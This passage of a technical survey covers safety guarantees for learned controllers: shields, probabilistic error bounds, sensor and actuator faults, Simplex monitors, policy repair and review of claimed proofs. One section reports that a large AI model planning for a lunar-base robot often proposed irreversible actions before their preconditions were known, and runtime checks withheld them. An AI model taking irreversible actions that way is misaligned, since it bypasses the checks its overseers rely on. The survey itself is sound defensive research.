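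Their method proves the invariant set by bounding the error from linearising the dynamics. At each step t, it simulates the learned policy's action followed by the backup, and it accepts the action only if all K simulations succeed. If the true chance of failure is above εₜ, the chance that all K succeed is below (1 − εₜ)ᴷ. To keep the chance of such a mistake below δₜ, the shield needs

**K = ln(1/δₜ) / ln(1/(1 − εₜ)).**

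Each check takes about 46,000 simulations when εₜ = 10⁻⁴ and δₜ = 0.01, and about 630 million when both are set to the hourly allowance of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

A constant risk per step, however small, cannot give a guarantee for unlimited time. Bastani and colleagues therefore shrink the allowed risk at each step as εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which adds up to ε over infinitely many steps. For ε = 0.001, the allowed risk falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ at the first step to 5 × 10⁻¹³ after an hour. They expect practical versions to keep it constant, which guarantees safety only per step.

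### A recovery shield that learns its model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, presents a method that replaces these simulations with one calculation and learns the dynamics during operation. The designer has to supply a linear backup controller and an invariant set for it. Disturbances must have a known limit, and sensor noise must follow a known normal distribution.

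The shield predicts N steps ahead, with one action from the learned policy followed by the backup. (The description of the algorithm mentions only the backup, but the definition of a recoverable state puts the policy's action first.) For each step, a Gaussian process gives a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the shield computes the ellipsoid

**(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z².**

It chooses z so that a standard normal variable is below z with probability 1 − εₜ. If every ellipsoid is inside the safe set and the last is inside the invariant set, the policy may act. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

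By the safety theorem, if the system starts in the invariant set and the allowances εₜ add up to ε over T steps, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses the same induction as for a deterministic backup, except that each return to the invariant set can fail with probability εₜ. A union bound then adds the allowances.

A second theorem connects the checks to the learned model. It assumes that the real dynamics and the backup are Lipschitz continuous, that the Gaussian process's error bounds hold, which has probability 1 − δ, and that its predictions are close to normally distributed. The complete guarantee therefore pays δ once and εₜ at every step. With εₜ = 10⁻⁴, it promises at least 98 per cent safety over 200 steps and 90 per cent over 1,000. (The results table gives εₜ as 10⁻⁵, but its bounds match 10⁻⁴.)

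The proof understates the risk of a single check. For εₜ = 10⁻⁴, z is 3.7, which is correct for one variable with one limit. A cart that balances a pole has four state variables, and if its state is normally distributed, an ellipsoid of this size contains it only 99.2 per cent of the time. The state must also lie in all N ellipsoids, and the proof doesn't add up these risks, although Li and Bastani do so for their boxes. The actual risk may be lower, because a state outside an ellipsoid can still be in the safe set, but the proof doesn't establish that. With N = 20, raising z to about 5.5 would fix both problems, but the ellipsoids would be almost 50 per cent wider and the shield would intervene more often.

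The assumption of normality is also doubtful in places. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions failed the paper's own statistical tests at 13 of 21 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, every evaluated run was safe. Some violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian process was still inaccurate, so the guarantee is useful only once the model is well calibrated. In one obstacle task, the shielded policy earned an average reward of 22.9. A method that only penalises violations during training earned 34.2, but all its runs were unsafe.

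In the task with the most state variables, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the robot stayed upright but never hopped. The shield's invariant set was very small and came from simulations instead of a proof.

The calculation was faster than sampling. On the cart-pole task, a 20-step check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 samples, though a car at 12 m/s travels 20 metres in 1.7 seconds.

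### Conformal prediction with reachability

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) avoid assuming smoothness or normal distributions. They train a neural network to predict the dynamics and use *conformal prediction* to bound its errors. The bound is the kth smallest error from n runs not used for training, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

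A plan with K steps needs a bound that holds at all of them together. A union bound allows each step a risk of α/K, but n runs cannot support a risk below 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, this limits the plan to 100 steps. An hour at 10 steps a second with a total risk of 0.001 would require 36 million runs. The alternative is to score each run by its largest weighted error at any step and calibrate that score. The risk α then applies to the whole run and is not divided among its steps. In the experiments, the two approaches mostly gave similar results.

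The computer adds the error bounds to the predicted states and checks whether the resulting sets touch an unsafe state. It repeats this for N random start states. If a fraction p of them passes, the theorem states that

**Pr(safe run) ≥ (p − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).**

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives a bound of only 83 per cent even if every start state passes.

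The theorem also assumes that the error bounds hold with probability 1 − α from every start state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over start states. If one start state in ten is on ice and the bounds always fail there, average coverage can still be 90 per cent, but a car that starts on ice has no protection. Average coverage is enough if the formula subtracts α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. This change lowers the best possible bound only slightly, from 82.9 to 82.6 per cent, but the guarantee then applies to a random start state rather than to each one.

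Across seven tasks, the method combined long verified horizons with high rewards. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while the five comparison methods gave them for at most 20. Some of those methods matched its guarantees in the drone tasks, but only because their drones hardly moved. The guarantee ends after K steps because the check doesn't require the system to finish in an invariant set.

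### Safe exploration with sampled dynamics

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) represent the uncertainty with M possible dynamics functions, drawn at random from a Gaussian process. They allow only policies that meet the safety limit under all M functions. As data arrive, they clip each function to the current error bounds.

If M is large enough, at least one function is within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. Tightening the safety limit by

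**ζ √m T² C / s**

covers the remaining difference. Here m is the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the largest cost per step and s the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2δ that the policy meets the limit in every episode, including during training. One δ covers the error bounds and the other the random draw, and the method pays each only once. The theorem needs a known B and at least one policy that meets the limit with room to spare under every initially plausible model.

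With B = 3, four state variables and δ = 0.01, the formula gives an M of at least 300 million functions, not counting a further term that grows as ζ shrinks. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case figure and report that far fewer functions are enough in practice.

The limit also applies to the expected total cost, not to every state:

**E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁] ≤ d.**

Suppose each unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other state has a cost of 0. Every episode with an unsafe state then has a total cost of at least 1, so the chance of such an episode is at most d. With d = 0.1, one episode in ten may contain an unsafe state even if the model is correct. A smaller d gives a stronger guarantee, but with d = 0.001, 100 steps and four state variables, the tightening fits within the limit only if ζ is below one twenty-millionth of the noise's standard deviation. Vignola and colleagues leave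 guarantees for every state to future work.

In two simulated tasks, the method stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. The method also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. The car improved on its initial policy while keeping collision costs within the limit. The car experiment used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and started from recordings of real drives.

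| Method | What it guarantees | How it pays for risk | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues | Every state is safe, for unlimited time | δ once | A known B, bounded noise and an initial safe set |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Every state in a run of T steps is safe | δ once, εₜ at each step | A calibrated model, near-normal predictions, a backup and an invariant set |
| Ma and colleagues | Every state in a run of K steps is safe | α per run, plus a sampling error | Calibration runs from the same policy and conditions |
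| Vignola and colleagues | Expected cost is within a limit in every episode | δ twice | A known B, Gaussian noise and an initial safe policy |

### When a new policy visits new states

An error rate measured under one policy may not apply to another. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 per cent of situations on wet roads and always right on dry ones. A policy that drives on wet roads 5 per cent of the time encounters an error 1 per cent of the time. If further training leads the policy to take a shortcut that puts it on wet roads half the time, the rate rises to 10 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. Training can also steer a policy towards such errors, because it favours routes that the model predicts are fast and safe, even when the prediction is wrong.

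Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) encountered this problem with an earlier shield, described in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. That shield works backwards from a safety rule to find which actions satisfy it. Suppose a car has a speed of 0.9 and a limit of 1. At each step, an acceleration a adds 0.1a to its speed, and noise adds up to 0.01. To obey the limit for two steps, the first acceleration must be at most 0.9 and the two accelerations must sum to at most 0.8. The shield picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

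Their theorem gives a probability of at least (1 − δ_M)ⁱ that the state after i steps is safe, where δ_M is an upper bound on the chance of a model error at each step. A separate formula for choosing δ_M is misprinted. For 99 per cent safety after four steps, it allows an error rate of 98 per cent, while the theorem requires about 0.25 per cent. The bound must hold for every state and action, but the training data come only from states that earlier policies visited. The analysis of rewards includes a term for the difference between the policy that gathered the data and the one in training, but the safety theorem does not.

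In tests on ten tasks, the shield reduced training violations by an average of 89 per cent compared with a standard constrained method, but it still allowed more than 1,000 violations on each of three tasks. The first policy runs without a shield because there is no model yet.

One response is to recalibrate after each change. Ma and colleagues collect new runs with the current policy in every round of training and calibrate their final bounds for a fixed policy, so any later change to the policy requires new calibration runs. Engineers also need fresh data if they calibrate 20 versions and release the one with the best result, because that version may have had a lucky calibration set.

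A uniform bound does not need recalibrating when the policy changes, because it covers every state and action regardless of which policy gathered the data. If a new policy would enter an unfamiliar region, the standard deviation there is large, and the planner of Prajapat and colleagues rejects the plan unless it is safe under every remaining function. Uniform bounds are therefore better for a machine that keeps learning while it operates, provided its engineers can justify their value of B. For a policy that will no longer change, calibration requires fewer assumptions about the dynamics, but the test conditions must match the operating conditions.

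## Faults in sensors, actuators and controllers

The proofs so far assume that the machine works. In the braking example, they assume that the brakes meet their specification, the sensor reports the true gap, and the computer runs the shield on time. Any of these components can fail. The designer can exclude each failure by assumption, include it in the over-approximated model, or give it a probability.

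### Three ways to treat a weak brake

Suppose a leak can cost the car half its braking force. To include the leak, the model must allow full braking to reduce the speed by as little as 1.5 m/s per second. The longest stopping distance from 12 m/s is then

**12 + 10.5 + 9 + 7.5 + 6 + 4.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 54 metres**

instead of 30. The car has to brake 24 metres earlier at every stop, although its brakes almost always work. In return, the guarantee holds even if the leak starts halfway through a stop, because the model allows weak braking in every step.

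If the designer excludes the leak, the car can wait to brake until the gap is 30 metres. If the leak happens anyway, the square of the speed at the barrier is 12² − 2 × 1.5 × 30 = 54, so the car hits it at about 7.3 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it does not cover runs in which the leak happens.

If the model gives a leak probability q, the car can also wait until 30 metres to brake, and the guarantee becomes "each stop succeeds with probability at least 1 − q". As with the braking range, showing that q is at most one in a million would take millions of test stops. Even at that rate, the union bound allows up to a 1 per cent chance of at least one failure in 10,000 stops.

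A safety guarantee that covers the failure restricts the car less if the failure is detected early. If the car detects the leak before approaching the barrier, it can slow to 8.75 m/s and then stop within 30 metres, even with half the braking force. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* for machines whose actuator strength is uncertain. They predict the backup manoeuvre using the current estimate of that strength and tighten the safety condition by a certified bound on the estimation error.

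### Actuator faults with probabilities

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, introduces MOSAIC, an early method for the probabilistic option. MOSAIC bounds the probability that a system controlled by a trained neural network reaches a failure state within k steps when its actuators are unreliable. For each action, the designer lists the sequences of actions that may actually happen in that time step, with their probabilities. A command that has no effect is an empty sequence, and a "sticky" command is the same action twice.

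An empty sequence leaves the state unchanged, which would be wrong for a moving car. A designer could instead replace "brake" with "hold the speed", which the format also allows.

There are infinitely many start states, so the computer groups them into boxes. It splits each box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. For every piece and every possible action sequence, it then computes a box that contains all the next states. This produces a finite model in which an opponent picks the piece and the fault model sets the probabilities. If state s lies in box ŝ, the theorem states that

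**Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ the highest probability of failure within k steps from ŝ.**

The bound holds because the boxes contain every real run, and a box counts as failed if any state in it has failed.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, where each action had a 0.2 probability of happening twice. For some start regions of the pendulum, the bound on the failure probability was zero, so no combination of repeated actions could cause a failure. However, the analysis covered only seven time steps and took about 50 minutes for the pendulum.

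MOSAIC also treats faults at different steps as independent. Suppose each braking command has a 1 per cent chance of doing nothing for a second and otherwise slows the car by 3 m/s. If the car starts to brake at 30 metres, its first four commands must all work, and under the model with one-second steps the risk of a crash is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. If it starts at 42 metres, it can tolerate any single failure, and the risk falls below 0.1 per cent.

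But if a broken brake line disables the first command, it disables all the others too, so the extra 12 metres do not help. If the brakes have a 1 per cent chance of failing for the whole stop, the risk is 1 per cent at either distance. MOSAIC's fault model cannot represent this kind of fault, because its probabilities depend only on the chosen action and not on what has already failed.

### Why a wrong reading is worse than a weak brake

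If the brakes are weak, the shield's check still starts from the car's true state. Its prediction is correct as long as the model covers a wide enough range of braking strengths, and the next measurement shows how much the car actually slowed. But a wrong sensor reading makes the check start from the wrong state.

Suppose the range sensor reads 12 metres too high. At a true gap of 30 metres, the shield receives a reading of 42 metres and lets the car hold its speed for another second. The car then starts to brake at 18 metres and, with the weakest permitted braking, hits the barrier at 6 m/s, even though the brake model covers everything the car did. Comparing predicted gaps with measured ones would not reveal the error, because a constant error shifts both by the same amount.

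The designer can account for a sensor error of limited size. If the reading is off by at most 2 metres, the check can start from every gap within 2 metres of it, and the car brakes 2 metres earlier. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats such errors as actuator errors, since a policy that acts on a slightly wrong estimate applies a slightly wrong input. If the input error is small enough, the system stays in the original safe set. For larger errors, the system is only guaranteed to stay in an inflated set, which includes some unsafe states. This approach suits policies whose actions change gradually with the estimate. With a shield that switches between holding and full braking, an error of one centimetre can change the action completely.

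A broken sensor may report anything, so its reading is consistent with every possible gap, including zero. If the model included all these gaps, no action would pass the check. The car therefore needs information from another sensor.

### A barrier function for several sensors

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the designer can list the possible *fault patterns*. Each pattern is a set of sensors that may fail together and then report anything, because of a defect or an attack. The controller knows the list but not which pattern has occurred. When the sensors in any two patterns are removed, the rest must still be enough to estimate the state. Three range sensors, any one of which may fail, meet this condition, but two do not.

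For each fault pattern i, the controller runs a filter that estimates the state without that pattern's sensors, so faults in those sensors don't affect the estimate. A barrier function gives the inputs that are safe as long as this estimate is within a margin γᵢ of the true state. An input that is safe for every estimate is safe whichever pattern has occurred.

In the braking example, the car could act on the shortest reading. A robot between two obstacles may have no such option, because one estimate may require it to steer left and another right. The controller therefore runs an extra filter for each pair of patterns, which ignores every sensor in either pattern. If estimates i and j differ by more than a limit αᵢⱼ, the controller discards each of the two that is more than αᵢⱼ/2 from the extra filter's estimate.

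The system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε under two conditions:

1. Whenever the estimates close to the boundary of the safe region agree within their limits, some input is safe for all of them.
2. If pattern i occurs, then with probability at least 1 − ε, estimate i always stays within γᵢ of the true state and within αᵢⱼ/2 of the estimate for every pair that includes i.

To see why, suppose pattern i occurs and estimate i stays within its limits, so the controller never discards it. If two estimates differ by more than αᵢⱼ, they cannot both be within αᵢⱼ/2 of the pair's estimate, so the controller discards at least one of them. The remaining estimates agree to within these thresholds, and the first condition guarantees an input that is safe for all of them, including estimate i. The usual barrier-function argument then shows that the system stays safe.

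The barrier function is a neural network. Training rewards a large safe region and penalises including an unsafe state in it or leaving the controller without a safe input at its boundary. A second theorem guarantees safety if both penalties are zero on a grid of training points whose spacing shrinks to zero.

Grids used in practice are much coarser. In one experiment, a spacecraft must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from a target. The grid has 4,096 points in six dimensions with a spacing of 1, so on average only about four points fall inside the forbidden zone around the target. Zero penalty at these points is weak evidence that the function is correct near that zone.

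In the other experiment, a robot drove past a pedestrian while an attacker falsified data from one of its two satellite-positioning sensors. The robot hit the pedestrian when it used a barrier function trained without faults, but not when it used the fault-tolerant one. The spacecraft results were similar. Both experiments used only two fault patterns. With only two, the assumptions guarantee that the sensors outside both patterns are sufficient by themselves, so the controller could have ignored every suspect sensor from the start. Three or more patterns would have been a better test, because then every sensor may be suspect.

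### The Simplex architecture

A controller can choose dangerous actions even when every sensor and actuator works. The *Simplex architecture* guards against this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the system. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on critical systems. A shield with a backup action works in much the same way.

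*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) requires the monitor to switch to the backup, a safe controller, if the proposed action could reach an unsafe state during the next control period or leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the end of it. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe by the same induction as with a backup action. The proof makes no assumption about the untrusted controller, so it covers bugs, poor training and attacks.

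To make the check fast, the monitor predicts the value of a barrier function h at the end of the period with a polynomial ĥ and subtracts a bound λ on the prediction error. It switches if

**ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0,**

or if the state is so close to the edge of the normal operating range that λ may not be valid.

Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own generators, whose voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. When a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched to the safe controller on average about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have reached the limit, so the rule was not very cautious. In ordinary runs, a neural network brought the voltage to its target faster than the safe controller did, and the monitor never intervened.

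*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the recoverable region for mobile robots by switching between several verified controllers.

Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because engineers should be able to retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying the monitor removes this advantage. Error rates measured under an earlier policy may also not hold under a new one.

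### When the whole computer crashes

If the safe controller shares a processor with the other components, an operating system crash stops it too. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, use a hardware timer that restarts the computer when a trusted component misses its deadline. The actuators repeat their last command during the restart. The monitor therefore approves an action only if the system would stay safe while that action continued for one control cycle and a full restart, and would be recoverable both at the end of the cycle and after the restart.

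Suppose a restart takes two seconds in the braking example. If the computer crashes just after commanding the car to hold 12 m/s, the car travels 36 metres before it can brake, and then needs up to 30 metres to stop. The car may therefore hold its speed only if the gap is at least 66 metres, rather than 42 metres. A crash during braking does no harm, because the brakes stay on.

This design covers bugs in the untrusted controller and operating-system failures that stop the trusted components from producing commands. It does not cover hardware faults or faults that make a trusted component produce a wrong command. It also assumes that after a restart, the safe controller can act at least once before the next system-level fault.

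### Missed obstacles in simulated driving

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Simplex architecture to a self-driving car whose neural network may overlook obstacles. A separate safety layer brakes if the network misses an obstacle. It uses a simple laser-based detector that provably finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

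An earlier version also braked for obstacles beside the lane. In the new design, the safety layer avoids this by using the network's estimate of lane positions, although safety standards normally forbid safety layers from relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. In that case, a fault in obstacle detection alone cannot cause a crash.

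If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault that nothing intercepts, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe action when both faults are present is

**f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁),**

compared with f₁ for the earlier version. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 20 to 56 per cent. Without any safety layer it would be 92 per cent.

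To simulate missed detections, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times per scenario.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier safety layer | 0% | 10% |
| Safety layer with lane estimates | 0% | 70% |

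Both safety layers stopped the car when the obstacle was in its lane, which ended the run. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the obstacle to a planner so that the planner could find another route, and 29 of 39 runs reached their destination.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work, that the lane estimates are correct, and that every obstacle is stationary. Independence between the lane and obstacle outputs requires only that neither feed into the other, and in the experiments a single network produces both. A fault in that network could therefore affect both at once, and the new design is riskier in that case.

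### An untrusted planner on the Moon

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) considers a robot that maintains an uncrewed lunar base. A large AI model chooses the robot's actions, and the study allows for the possibility that this planner may always be wrong. Most mistakes only cause delays, but two kinds of action are irreversible. Removing a module from a powered unit damages the connector, and cargo locks in place once it is handed over.

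The software that carries out the plans records each relevant fact as true, false or unknown. It marks a fact as true or false only on the basis of trusted initial data or measurements, not the planner's claims or the inventory records. The software permits a reversible action unless a precondition is recorded as false, but it permits an irreversible action only if every precondition is recorded as true. If one of those is unknown, the software orders the set of measurements that would settle it with the fewest resources. Permission from Earth is also a precondition, so the robot cannot remove a module from a powered unit until that permission arrives.

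The theorem states that no irreversible action starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the records are. The proof is by induction. At the start, every fact recorded as true or false is correct. Measurements add only correct facts, and an inconclusive measurement after an action resets the affected facts to unknown. So whenever the software permits an irreversible action, the action's preconditions are actually true.

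This guarantee relies on two assumptions: conclusive measurements are correct, and actions change only the facts that the model lists as their effects. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the robot took no hazardous action, even when every plan with an irreversible step contained an injected fault or every inventory record was false. Under a rule that also allowed irreversible actions when their preconditions were unknown, the robot took a hazardous action in 7 per cent of trials.

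Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong measurements. At error rates of up to 2 per cent, no trial contained a hazardous action. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5 per cent, and in 4 at 10 per cent. In a detailed simulation of the robot, 0.72 per cent of sensor values were wrong. The trials drew errors independently, but a shadow across a camera's view could cause many errors at once.

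In the detailed simulation, the AI model often proposed irreversible actions too early. The software withheld all 23 proposals whose preconditions were unknown, including four that the researchers had inserted, and no hazardous action occurred in 58 runs. In five runs, though, an item ended up off its support, where the robot could not retrieve it. The theorem's guarantee does not cover such losses because the model classes picking up and placing items as reversible.

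The robot can wait for a measurement because standing still is safe, but a car moving at 12 m/s cannot, so not knowing the gap is itself a reason to brake.

### Finding and repairing policy faults

A decision is a policy fault if it gives up the last guaranteed way to stay safe, so whether it counts as one depends on which component failures the model includes. If the brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s², the car can safely hold 12 m/s at 60 metres. If they may deliver only 1.5 m/s², holding that speed is a policy fault, because it leaves 48 metres when the car may need 54.

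Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repair such decisions in a loop:

1. Search for runs that end in a forbidden state.
2. Find the policy faults on those runs.
3. Change the policy so that it chooses differently in those states.
4. When the search finds no new faults, try to prove the policy safe. If the proof fails and produces an unsafe run, return to step 2.

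The policies are sets of decision trees. Each tree sorts the state into one of its leaves, which contains a score for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. The repair solves

**minimise the total change in scores, such that in every faulty state another action beats the faulty one.**

If holding has a total of 3.4 and braking 3.0, changes that add up to slightly more than 0.4 are enough to switch the chosen action. The changes also affect other states that share the same leaves, so a repair can fix similar faults that the search never found. If two faulty states share all their leaves but need different actions, the program adds a tree that separates them.

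A repair guarantees only that the policy avoids the old action. The replacement may also be a fault, so the loop stores every fault it finds. If the number of states is finite and a safe policy exists, the loop produces a provably safe policy given enough time and memory, because it has only finitely many faulty decisions to remove. If no safe policy exists, the proof step can keep returning the same unsafe run, which may contain no fault because it was unsafe from the start.

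The repaired policy was provably safe in six of 21 benchmark problems. In most of the others, the proof ran out of time or memory, so only tests support the improvement there. In a car-following task, the original policy was unsafe from 22.4 per cent of the test start states and the repaired policy from none. Blocking only the exact faulty decisions left the figure at 22.4 per cent, so the repair had generalised beyond those decisions.

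Repairs can also make a policy less useful. In one block-stacking problem, the repaired policy was safe from every test state, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92 to 37 per cent because the policy started looping.

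## Checking a claimed guarantee

Suppose a supplier delivers a driving policy with the claim that it is "proved safe", and someone else has to decide whether to rely on it. A computer can check the individual steps of the proof, so most of the reviewer's work concerns what surrounds them. The following order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Read the quantifiers, which are the words "for every" and "there is" in the claim.
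2. List all the assumptions.
3. Test whether the assumptions can hold together, and whether the proof still needs the controller to do anything.
4. Confirm that the model in the proof is the one in the code.
5. Test the assumptions against reality.

### Reading the claim

The order of the quantifiers matters. In the braking example with one-second steps, the claim "for every braking strength, there is a gap from which the car stops in time" allows a different gap for each strength, such as 21 metres at 5 m/s² and 30 metres at 3 m/s². The braking strength isn't known in advance, so safety requires the stronger claim that there is one gap, here 30 metres, from which the car stops in time at every permitted strength.

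A theorem rarely states all the assumptions behind a guarantee. The main theorem of *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* states only the containment assumption. The three assumptions about the human are in the definition of "safe modulo fault", and a separate assumption is that both cars start in a safe equilibrium. The equations also assume that the robot knows the exact state and that the robot and human take turns acting. The paper describes this turn-taking as reasonable if the time steps are small enough.

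The assumptions may also contradict each other. Suppose a specification assumes that the brakes never deliver more than 5 m/s² and that the car always stops from 12 m/s within 12 metres. Stopping in that distance requires at least 6 m/s², so no run satisfies both assumptions, and the claim is trivially true of every policy. A reviewer can rule this out by asking for one concrete run that satisfies every assumption, although some proofs that pass this test are still worthless.

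### An obstacle that gets out of the way

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, construct two such proofs for a self-driving car that has to stop for stationary obstacles. In each control cycle of their model, four things happen:

1. The environment places the obstacle.
2. The ordinary driving software requests an acceleration.
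3. A safety controller passes the request on or replaces it with maximum braking.
4. The car moves for up to T seconds.

No controller could avoid hitting an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, so the model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. The model applies this assumption again in every cycle, which makes it less reasonable than it sounds.

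The safety controller in the first model is faulty. It passes on a request if the car cannot reach the obstacle within the next cycle, but doesn't check whether the car can still stop afterwards. Suppose the car is at rest 1 metre from the obstacle, a cycle lasts 1 second, and the car's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². Full acceleration would take the car exactly 1 metre, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². One second later, the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. At a braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop.

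A stationary obstacle would now cause a crash, but the assumption requires at least 0.54 metres of free road at the start of the next cycle, so the proof excludes every run in which the obstacle stays still. In the remaining runs, the obstacle has jumped forward by at least 0.44 metres and the car is safe. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore accepts the proof, with "the car has not passed the obstacle" as the invariant.

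To detect this flaw, the reviewer first specifies which obstacle movements the model ought to allow. Here, the obstacle may stay in place or move away. The condition that Selvaraj and colleagues give is:

**In every state that satisfies the invariant, the environment model permits every one of these movements.**

If this condition holds and every control cycle preserves the invariant, the controller also preserves it when the obstacle stays still, so the controller cannot depend on the obstacle moving out of the way.

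In the braking example, a shield with the same flaw would let the car hold 12 m/s at a gap of 30 metres, which leaves 18 metres when the car needs 24 to stop. This state satisfies the invariant "the gap is not negative", but the environment model doesn't allow the barrier to stay where it is, so the condition fails and exposes the flaw. With the stronger invariant "the car can still stop in time", the condition holds, but the safety proof fails, as it should, because the faulty shield lets the car leave the invariant set.

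### A controller with nothing to do

The second model keeps the faulty controller and assumes that the ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car cannot reach it within the cycle, whatever the safety controller does. The proof succeeds, but the assumptions exclude every run in which the controller's mistakes would matter.

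Asking for one concrete run doesn't reveal this problem, because plenty of runs satisfy the assumptions. The reviewer should instead delete the controller from the model and try to prove that the invariant still holds. If the proof succeeds, it says nothing about the controller. For a sound claim, someone must show the opposite:

**Without the controller, at least one permitted run starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and leaves it.**

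Such a run can be hard to find in a large model, so Selvaraj and colleagues also prove a version that splits the search into two steps. The reviewer first looks for a permitted obstacle position and request that break the invariant, and then shows that the car's motion does not restore it. If the first search fails, the assumptions about the environment or the driving software are too strong.

The corrected controller requires enough room for one cycle at full acceleration and for stopping afterwards. In the numerical example this comes to 1.67 metres, so the controller rejects the request at 1 metre. The results for all three models are:

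| Model | Invariant | Safety proof | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Car has not passed the obstacle | Succeeds | Fail |
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Car can still stop | Fails | Hold |
| Controller has nothing to do | Car has not passed the obstacle | Succeeds | Fail |
| Corrected | Car has not passed the obstacle | Succeeds | Fail |
| Corrected | Car can still stop | Succeeds | Hold |

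In the fourth row, the controller is correct but the invariant is too weak to show it, so a failed condition doesn't prove that the controller is faulty. The second condition is easy to satisfy because it requires only one run in which the controller matters. A proof can meet it and still leave out most of the dangerous situations.

### Is the proved model the one in the code?

A paper or safety report can contain several versions of the same model. In the worked example in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, a state is unsafe if two points are too close together, while in the experiments it is unsafe if two rectangles overlap. According to the appendix, the experiments use a human backup set with no upper limit on braking, but the set listed for them limits braking to one unit of deceleration. Whether the guarantee covers a cornered driver who brakes harder than that depends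 on which set the code uses.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) avoids such differences by generating the code from the proved model. It turns the model into a shield with a fallback action, and a compiler with its own correctness proof turns the shield into machine code. Computers cannot store most real numbers exactly, so the shield calculates with intervals that contain the true values. If an interval is too wide to tell whether an action is permitted, the shield uses the fallback.

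Several parts must still be trusted, including the core software of two theorem provers, a hand-written parser and the programs that solve arithmetic problems. The untrusted controller must also be unable to overwrite the shield's memory. Above all, the sensor drivers must report correct values. The small test robot's laser sensor detects about 94 per cent of obstacles and can be off by 3 centimetres.

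The robot drove at 10 to 25 centimetres per second towards an obstacle 75 centimetres away. One controller was designed to speed up near the obstacle, but the shield overrode it and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short. A test like this is worth requesting for any shield, because a well-behaved policy may never trigger the shield.

Most projects lack a tool chain that generates code from the verified model. *From Timed Automata to Go* calls the step from a verified model to reliable software a major challenge, especially when the software has to work with older, unverified systems. Without generated code, the reviewer has to check by hand that the constants, units, action sets and time steps in the software match those in the model.

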